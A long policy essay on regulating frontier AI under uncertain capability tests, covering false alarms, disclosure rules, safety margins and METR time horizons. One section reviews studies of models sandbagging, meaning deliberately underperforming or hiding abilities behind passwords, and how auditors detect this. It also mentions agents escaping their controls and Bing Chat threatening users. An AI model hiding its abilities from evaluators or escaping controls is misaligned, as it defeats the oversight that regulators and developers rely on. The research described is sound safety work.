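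The wrong-object argument is weakest for harms that arise inside the developer before release. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, there was no criminal customer to stop and no product on the market. Two months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

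Kapoor and Narayanan think the break-in happened mainly because OpenAI had not put adequate controls around its agents, and that known methods would have prevented it. They did not conclude that regulators should concentrate on the model. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. This fits their original position, with the developer's own network as the setting that matters. An inspector could check an agent's permissions and internet access without testing the model. But Kapoor and Narayanan also expect more capable agents to require better controls, so somebody will have to measure what the agents can do to tell whether the controls are good enough.

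In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced their own research organisation, which will frequently test AI on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research. They still want resilience to be central, and they see efforts to make models behave well as only one defence among several.

### Arbitrary power

Because of sampling error, the model's measured score of 56% means its true score could be above or below a legal limit of 60%. An official could cite the top of the margin to block its release or the bottom to help the company, and a weaker test would give officials more of this power. Either claim would be truthful, so a rival developer would find it hard to prove favouritism.

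Anthropic raised this worry about the regulator that SB 1047 would have created. It called the agency's mandate "broad yet vague" and reported fears that the agency's opinions or political agenda might harm start-ups and independent developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Meta also objected to vagueness and overreach, more than to the quality of the tests, when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the law it was meant to implement.

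In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) objects to the government having the power to refuse a model's release, an objection that better tests would not meet. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a think tank, was responding to reports that the White House might review models before release. China began by making internet platforms register their algorithms, and later required security assessments for public AI services. Over time, Loesel writes, officials withheld approval until a model also met their ideological demands. An American government could start by asking for protection against cyberattacks and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel does not fault the tests themselves, praises the federal testing centre, CAISI, for its "rigorous evaluations", and wants companies to keep using it voluntarily.

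Other critics distrust the evaluators. Abdu and Jacobs argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that relying on evaluations to govern AI shifts power in policymaking, and point out that AI companies have a key role in designing and marketing them. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, replied that it takes no money from leading AI developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties might leave few people able to do the work.

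Governments usually limit arbitrary power through procedure, and they can do so even when tests are poor. A law could require a regulator to publish its methods and standards before testing a model, to give written reasons for its decisions, and to allow appeals. It could also require evaluators to disclose their interests and prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators. If the law fixed these procedures but left the tests open to revision, the tests could change as the science improved. Anthropic suggested a similar procedure for one part of SB 1047, under which officials would have had to invite public comment before raising the size threshold.

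Loesel answers that a later administration will inherit the power and use it for political ends, however well its designers meant. Procedures do erode, and China's rules started out light. But keeping testing voluntary protects developers less than Loesel supposes, because the government can stop a release without a testing law. The executive order of June 2026 kept testing voluntary, as a timeline from the Hoover Institution records, yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

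### False alarms

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches all 5 but also flags a fifth of the harmless ones. It will flag 24 models, 19 of them harmless. When danger is rare, even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms, and contamination adds more.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the law then requires. A company that runs a model on its own computers may only have to add filters, which will refuse some innocent questions. An open developer does not have that option, so a false alarm may stop publication altogether. This would matter because, as Lofgren explained in her letter, many smaller companies rely on advanced models that they could never afford to build and can use only because larger companies publish them. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that SB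 1047's restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Lofgren and Li were objecting to liability and shutdown requirements, not to inflated scores, but a mistaken test result could cause the same losses.

A false alarm could also make people less safe. Defenders use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that if developers make models useless for this work, defenders will lose a tool, while determined attackers will train their own models.

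One remedy is for a high score to require closer study instead of blocking a release. Medical screening works this way, since a positive result on a cheap test normally leads to a better test before anyone operates. The closer study should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had helped develop a framework for this. Under it, open models appeared to add little risk when used to automate the search for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to produce sexual images of people without their consent. A regulator using this method could clear a model that scored well on a virology test but offered nothing beyond what a search engine provides.

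Such findings go out of date, however. By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were describing AI-driven cyberattacks as an urgent risk. Their earlier judgement may have been right about the models of 2024, but a permanent exemption based on it would have been a mistake. Closer study also takes time. If it takes several months, an open developer may publish a model that is already outdated, and Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests that the result could still be ambiguous. The false-alarm objection therefore remains strong for open models, but these are also the models that nobody can recall if they pass a test they should have failed.

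In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to calculate how many harmless models are worth holding back to stop one dangerous model. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe or the total benefits that restrictions would prevent. They prefer policies that help whichever side turns out to be right, and they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their position is coherent, but it too assigns a burden of proof, since it lets developers release their models when the evidence is inconclusive. If one of those models helped someone make a pathogen, the victims would be people who never agreed to take that risk.

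## The case for rules that gather evidence first

A law could let a developer release the model that scored 56% but require it to publish how long the testers had, what access they got and who paid them. The developer would also have to report serious incidents, let independent researchers test the model, and leave its employees free to warn the government. The health-security official would learn how hard the testers had tried, and the rival's lawyer might learn whether the questions had leaked.

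Supporters of this third position think uncertainty justifies regulation, but they would require developers to disclose information before restricting what developers do. They would divide the burden of proof by letting a developer go ahead when the evidence of danger is inconclusive, as long as it discloses that evidence.

### Process before substance

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a duty to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because governments learn more through them.

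Mistakes also do less harm under process rules. A law that covers every model above a certain amount of computing power will catch some harmless ones. Banning their release would deprive the public of useful models, while requiring developers to register them would only create unnecessary paperwork for some companies. A computing threshold may therefore be accurate enough for a registration requirement even if it is too crude for a ban.

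The main worry in the paper is that governments will require so much evidence before acting that they never get it, because the supply of evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, such as subtle social biases that remain after developers train a model not to insult anyone. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds and may overlook problems such as caste discrimination. Their most influential papers discuss performance far more than users' rights. The companies that face regulation also fund or carry out much of the research.

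Selective disclosure is the strongest of these points, and the one a disclosure law could most directly fix. Researchers' backgrounds are weak evidence of whether a virology test is accurate, and company funding is a reason to check a finding but does not refute it. The biases also don't all hide danger. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) defends similar policies but mentions a cynical theory that AI executives overstate risks so that regulators will rely on them for guidance.

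Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators. Nine would require developers to document things such as internal and external risk assessments, security measures, use of computing power, and any shutdown procedures. Two more would give the authorities access to these documents and the public access to redacted versions, and would let courts compare one developer's documents with another's. The other four call for government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

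Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company that looks for a danger and records it can therefore be worse off than one that never looked. A duty to document removes that advantage of not looking. When Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully met only one of the 15 goals, which was to have a government institute.

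Process and substance are harder to separate than the food example suggests. Labels on AI-generated content change the product, and requiring a developer to complete an outside assessment before release delays the release. A legislature could allow the release while the assessors work, but if the developer publishes the model's weights, the assessors' report may come too late to matter.

### The California report

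Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 article by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, including Arvind Narayanan. Bommasani's group had the opposite worry and wanted a high standard of evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues replied that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were easy to agree with but too vague to act on.

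Bommasani then became a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but it recommends much of what Casper and colleagues wanted, under the motto "trust but verify".

They also accept evidence other than observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do, and argue that policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies. This is partly because they consider AI evaluation too immature to support the kind of standard used in medicine, where randomised trials are often decisive. Lofgren had treated the same immaturity as a reason to hold back on regulation.

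A broader standard also admits weaker evidence, and history is especially easy to interpret in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as a warning, because its designers built it for a small, trusted community and the security flaws proved very hard to remove later. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite the early internet as a case where the American government did well by leaving it alone. Both lessons are plausible, so the history cannot settle when a government should intervene.

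The recommendations on disclosure are better supported. A 2024 index of leading developers' openness gave them an average score of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing what happens once people use their models. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know the conditions of outside tests, including whether the developer restricted what the testers could disclose. They also favour legal protection for independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or lawsuits. Whistleblowers may also lack protection, because most whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

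For incidents after release, they suggest starting with a short list of harms that developers must report and users may report. They acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as happens with reactions to vaccines. Reading the reports also takes staff. By one estimate, a federal system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years.

One of their suggestions would undo some of this, because a developer could be exempt from mandatory incident reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. Incident reports are valuable largely because tests miss things, so thorough testing is a weak reason to exempt a developer from filing them.

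### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, put more weight on what the government itself can do. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what form this will take. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee AI and will need years to learn how. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to write good ones.

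Rules that gather evidence first would have developers publish some information and send more sensitive details to a government agency in confidence. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Audits would come next. Governments would also hire more experts, help companies guard against theft, and let agencies update legal definitions, which can quickly become outdated. SB 1047 set a $100 million threshold for training costs, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

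Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even if there were a 95% chance that the money was wasted, a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify it. This argument depends on ignoring every downside except public spending. They are right that five emails would not slow anyone down, but they concede that audits are more of a burden, and a badly designed audit could delay a release for months.

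### Is asking for more evidence a delaying tactic?

Tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty as a strategy. Bommasani and colleagues recount that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty of the science, while research they funded privately supported the link. "Doubt is our product", one executive explained. Oil companies later used a similar strategy. ExxonMobil publicly called forecasts of global warming speculative, while its own researchers forecast it fairly accurately.

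Casper and colleagues see a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in these cases and fear that calls for evidence-based AI policy will serve the same purpose. They present three statements about insufficient evidence and ask readers to guess who made each one. The statements came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Lofgren and other members of Congress writing about SB 1047 in 2024, and a scientist arguing against climate action in 1990. Their similarity shows very little, because the same sentence can be false about cigarettes and true about an AI bill. An honest scientist who thought a new drug was useless would say much the same thing.

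Whether a critic has a financial interest in an AI company does not settle whether the critic is right that a test is poor. The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the main subject of this dispute, the quality of AI tests. Tobacco companies denied a link between smoking and disease that their own research supported, whereas the weaknesses of AI tests are real, and advocates of strict regulation stress them too. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Still, outsiders cannot rule out that some AI company is hiding a damaging result, which is an argument for disclosure.

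Some conduct would be good evidence of bad faith:

- A company tells the public that a danger is speculative while its own files treat the danger as real.
- An opponent of a rule says that more research must come first, and then opposes the research too, or the access and disclosure that researchers would need.
- A critic never says what evidence would be enough, or asks for more whenever somebody supplies it.

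A person can honestly object to one disclosure duty because it would expose trade secrets or help attackers, but opposition to every version is much harder to explain. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that regulators should take a new approach only once they understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. This condition is reasonable if Casado also supports the testing and disclosure that would measure the added risk. Otherwise it could postpone regulation forever.

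Newsom does fairly well by this standard, since he followed his veto with a request for expert advice, and California then passed a transparency law. The 2024 article also does better than Casper and colleagues feared. They had complained that it did not disclose the industry ties of five of its authors, and readers should have known about those ties. But two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which called for much more disclosure from the industry.

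Advocates of precaution should face the same checks. Someone who welcomes every alarming test result but would not relax a rule in response to any result is not really asking for evidence either.

### Who gives regulators evidence

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before finalizing it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence cited in these comments. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. After removing duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and a few other kinds of file, they had 2,664 left.

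The researchers used a language model to extract the citations. In 101 documents they had annotated by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the form of the citation. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, then compared different kinds of commenter while controlling for comment length.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to businesses | Research articles, relative to businesses |
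|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for those businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. Over half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another.

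Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which an industry gains control over regulators by flooding them with technical material. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone work this way. They add that companies' thin citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as "a potential delay tactic". Their data cannot support that remark, because they did not record whether a comment favoured or opposed a rule, or whether its author had ever called for more evidence. They also did not examine how commenters used their citations, or whether regulators paid any attention.

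Counting citations also misses the most important evidence here, such as a company's unpublished tests of its own model. A company could describe such a test without citing anything, and a regulator might learn more from it than from 30 journal articles. The study shows that businesses cite little outside research in their comments. An agency that wants to know what is in a company's files will probably have to require disclosure.

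### Is disclosure too slow?

People who fear an imminent catastrophe object that incident reports come only after the harm. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, reporting it will not undo the release. Incidents have also already tested voluntary reporting. By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced that AI agents had escaped their controls. That month Mackenzie Arnold, a colleague of Winter and Bullock, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026).

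Winter and Bullock admit that preparation may eventually stop being enough. They reply that a government that starts learning only in an emergency will act late and clumsily. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, adds that people who want stricter rules should still prefer this approach to the status quo.

That is true if a modest law does not take the place of a stronger one, but it might. The first federal rule on tobacco was a disclosure rule that required cigarette packets to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for it to avoid something stronger. Congress also passes few laws, which is a reason to doubt that it would soon follow a disclosure law with a stricter one. Winter and Bullock mention that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, though they use the figure to argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal one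 exists.

A legislature could instead write the stricter rule now and state what would bring it into force. Winter and Bullock favour such conditional rules but do not say what should trigger them. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that a rule take effect only once an affordable AI tool can determine which models it covers. In its example, the tool could wrongly include no more than 1% of models and wrongly miss no more than 1%. This would address the complaint that the tests are too immature, since the rule would not take effect until they improved. But it would give no protection if a dangerous model arrived before an accurate tool did, and a hostile administration could delay declaring that the tool existed.

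### Is disclosure a first step to licensing?

Opponents of regulation fear that an agency with more staff and information will look for ways to use them. Winter and Bullock call this the worry about "giving the government a hammer", and because of it they don't propose wider emergency powers. They respond that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that a government that understands AI is less likely to overreact in a crisis.

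Hiscott replies that process rules are unlikely to lead to overreach, because legislators would first have to pass new substantive rules. This is legally correct, but the first set of rules could make the second politically easier to pass. Casper and colleagues have a better reply. They accept that disclosure may lead to stricter rules, but only if the information persuades people that stricter rules are needed, and they see no good reason to protect a democracy from information. Their reply is convincing if the information is sound, which is another reason to publish the testing conditions along with the score.

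The critics are right that these duties would affect how developers behave, and Casper and colleagues intend them to. If a court can compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals, the most careful company's practices may become the standard that every company has to meet. The duties are still much less restrictive than licensing, because nobody needs permission to release a model.

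Audits could bring rules that gather evidence much closer to licensing. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a company has followed its own safety plan and whether the plan is adequate. Auditors can do the first check mainly from records, but the second requires them to judge how safe is safe enough. If the law then barred companies with inadequate plans from releasing their models, it would create a licence. A legislature that wants information without licensing could require auditors to publish their opinion of the plan, with no penalty for companies whose plans they find inadequate.

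## Do tests understate what a model can do?

The health-security official treated a score of 56% as a minimum. Whether that score justifies new safeguards depends partly on how far the model's real ability is likely to exceed it. Researchers have studied this gap in two ways. Some give the model more help and computing time to see whether its score rises. Others train a model to hide an ability and then ask a separate team to find it.

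### Why a score is a lower bound

Suppose a model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly when testers type in each question and accept the first reply. The same model might score higher if the prompt included a few solved examples or asked it to reason step by step. Testers could also give it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code and read the error messages. Software around the model, which researchers call a scaffold, can help it split up a long task and keep notes.

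Testers could also allow more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The extra attempts only help a user who can tell which one succeeded. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, but someone trying to grow a pathogen might need weeks to learn which of ten sets of instructions was right.

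Testers could give a model more computing time, which lets it work longer on each attempt. They could also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a developer could object that they are testing a different model. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, whether the weights were published or stolen.

A skilled user can try all these methods and keep whichever works best. The best result cannot be worse than the result of the one method the testers chose, so unless luck or leaked questions raised the testers' score, it is a lower bound on how well the model can do on that test. The score does not show whether the test measures the danger.

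A prompt can also supply an ability the model lacks, rather than bring out one it already has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, whose experiments on hidden abilities appear below, give the example of translating French words. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to bring out what it knows, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. This distinction matters less to regulators than to scientists, because an attacker can also paste in a dictionary.

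### How much extra effort adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results for techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and estimated how much computing power the initial training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times as much as was actually used, and for some more than 20 times. For instance, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train.

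These gains took little computing power. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. At that price, 0.01% would cost $5,000, not counting the researchers' labour. Many more people can therefore improve a leading model than can build one.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the inventors of a technique may have chosen benchmarks on which it did well. An estimate can also be large because extra training barely helps on a particular benchmark, which makes any other improvement look enormous. The review is good evidence that gains after training are common and cheap, but its estimates are a poor guide to how many points to add to a given score.

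Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and two universities have since run a more direct test, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI use far more tokens than testers usually allow. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each model tried every task ten times and could submit many answers within each try. In half of the tries, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right.

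| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
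| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual limits understated models' ability by a lot on two of the five tests but hardly at all on HealthBench, where scores barely changed even at more than 600 times the usual limit. Both large gains varied widely between models, and the 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath amounts to less than one and a half problems, because the sample had only twelve. The small gain on Terminal-Bench understates the effect of the limit, because the researchers raised it by less than half and all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit.

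The results on hacking matter more for regulation. In earlier work, the institute gave ten models 71 challenges in which they had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Those scores are minimums, because an attacker with more money could have run the models for longer.

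Newer models usually scored higher when the limit was large, solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. A limit that was adequate for last year's models may therefore hide more of what this year's models can do. But newer models gained less from splitting the same computing power among ten separate attempts, and a few did worse that way than with one long attempt. A correction based on how much older models gained from extra attempts could be too large for newer ones.

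Only a user who could recognise a correct answer would get the full measured gain. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model had not identified which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting repeated answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether its answers were correct, and 9.3 points when they did not.

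A smaller result in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can organise scattered information, fits this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored an average of 1.0 point lower when set to a higher level of reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. Combining the results of three runs also made almost no difference, but using the answer key to choose the best of the three added 4.5 points. The higher setting used only 12% more tokens, so the experiment cannot show what ten times as many would do, but it suggests that more effort does not automatically raise a score.

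### Models that hide an ability

More testing effort may not reveal what a model can do if the model is underperforming on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Neither experiment showed a model underperforming without being told or trained to.

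In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. The password let the researchers check how much ability a model was hiding. They then tried to recover that ability without using the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example contains so little information.

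Poor examples recovered less of the model's hidden ability, no matter how many the researchers used. When they had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad, rewarding the good ones often worked. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is effective for current models but may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, as could happen if a model's hidden ability exceeds any human expert's.

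A year later, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover by altering the models' internal workings as well as their answers. Better prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a coding task. A tester who can only send prompts might therefore recover a model's full ability on one test and miss much of it on another.

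In all these experiments the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, but real testers don't know whether a model is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute that tested how well people do without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and gave some of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the second team. That team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

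In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could prompt the models, read their answers and inspect their internal activity, but could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release hid its ability on many tests.

The testers had another 80 person-hours for the second phase and could now fine-tune the models. Training on one correct example quickly showed that the model they had wanted to release was sandbagging, and they also cleared one of the honest models. But they stopped suspecting the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on a hacking test, because they had no time to train it on that test. They finished with two correct answers out of five, one fewer than they would have got by calling every model honest.

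Later analysis showed that training on one example of the hacking task would have raised the second sandbagger's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Training therefore both uncovers a hidden ability and teaches the model to do the task better. For the same reason, one of the honest models gained ten points on difficult science questions after training and remained under suspicion.

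Recovering hidden ability was therefore much easier than proving that a model had hidden it. Recovery may be enough for a regulator who only wants to know what someone able to fine-tune the model could get it to do, but a regulator who wants to punish a developer for cheating also needs the proof. Greenblatt and colleagues compare such a developer to Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' high emissions.

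Outside testers rarely work under the conditions of the second phase. The two phases took 240 person-hours in total, or six weeks' work for one person, while the testers who complained to Axios sometimes had only days. Even with more time, a tester who can only send prompts cannot use the method that worked best.

Taylor and colleagues warn against reading too much into either the failure or the success. They had only one team of investigators, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. They had also trained the models directly to hide an ability, which resembles cheating by a developer more than scheming by a model. A model that reasoned about its own sandbagging might reveal it in what it writes, or it might resist the training. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag reliably without detection unless specially trained to, but they offer no strong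 assurance of this.

Researchers have since looked for methods that depend less on access to good examples. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the researchers first write the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue. This recovers part of the hidden ability without training or demonstrations, and they use the resulting change to look for the components inside the model that hide the rest. Partial recovery helps show that an ability is hidden, but it gives testers only a lower bound on that ability.

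### What a safety margin does

Suppose a law requires strong safeguards for any model able to score 60 on a test of dangerous ability. A new model scores 40, but similar models' scores rose by 10 to 25 points when testers put more effort into them. The new model is therefore plausibly able to score between 50 and 65, a range that includes the legal threshold.

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" for this situation, meaning that protections would begin at a level below the one considered dangerous. Here is how three versions of the rule would treat four imaginary models:

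| Measured score | Plausible ability | No margin: act at 60 | 10-point margin: act at 50 | 25-point margin: act at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–45 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 40 | 50–65 | Exempt | Exempt | Safeguards |
| 48 | 58–73 | Exempt | Exempt | Safeguards |
| 55 | 65–80 | Exempt | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Without a margin, the law exempts even the model that scored 55, which would pass the threshold after the smallest gain seen so far. A 10-point margin catches that model but misses the one that scored 48, which would probably reach 60 too. A 25-point margin catches every model that could plausibly reach 60, including some that never would. If the model that scored 40 would have gained only 12 points, its developer pays for safeguards that the law was not meant to require. An open developer would lose the most, as with any false alarm.

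The choice of margin depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so the test alone cannot determine it. But a margin lets the official answer the objection that "we cannot rule it out" applies to every model. With a 25-point margin, the official can exempt a model that scored 20, require safeguards for one that scored 56, and cite past measurements as the reason.

Those measurements are only as good as the cases behind them. Nothing guarantees that the next gain will be below 25 points, especially for a model that makes better use of long runs than its predecessors did. The margin can also be too large. If the testers have already used good tools and allowed many attempts, adding the full 25 points would count the same gains twice. (The table also ignores sampling error.)

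A sensible rule would add a margin to a model's score for whatever the testers missed, and shrink that margin when the developer shows that it has tested hard. Suppose a developer spends ten times as much on elicitation and the score rises only from 40 to 42. If the regulator then accepts a margin of ten points, and 52 is still below the threshold, the model stays exempt. This gives developers a reason to find out what their models can do, whereas a fixed threshold with no margin rewards them for stopping early.

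A margin also has to last longer if the developer publishes the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again when somebody invents a better scaffold, and add safeguards if the score jumps. A developer that publishes the weights can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so its margin would need to cover improvements that nobody has thought of yet. Because nobody can measure those improvements, any margin for open models is largely a guess.

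### Tests that models outgrow

A test also stops being informative when models can do nearly all of it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. The problem was worse by March, when *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already considered the forecasts for software much too conservative.

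Harder tasks allowed clearer measurements in the autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. At that pace, the leading time horizon grows about 3.2-fold in six months (2 to the power of 6/3.6), and the range Cotra gave for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress.

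An evaluation that takes four months to run and two to publish would thus describe models with less than a third of the time horizon of the newest ones. Its results might be accurate for the models it tested, but it would be a mistake to use them as evidence about newer models, or to assume that a margin based on last year's models still applies.

The pace of growth is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the six-month growth between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The blogger could not test whether METR had used more skilled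 people to time its harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

How much improvement a 3.2-fold increase represents also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models are now well past that range, so their recent growth is, if anything, more impressive than the same multiple would have been earlier. These results do not measure the ability to build weapons, and a regulator should not assume that this ability is improving at the same pace.

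### What both sides can take from this

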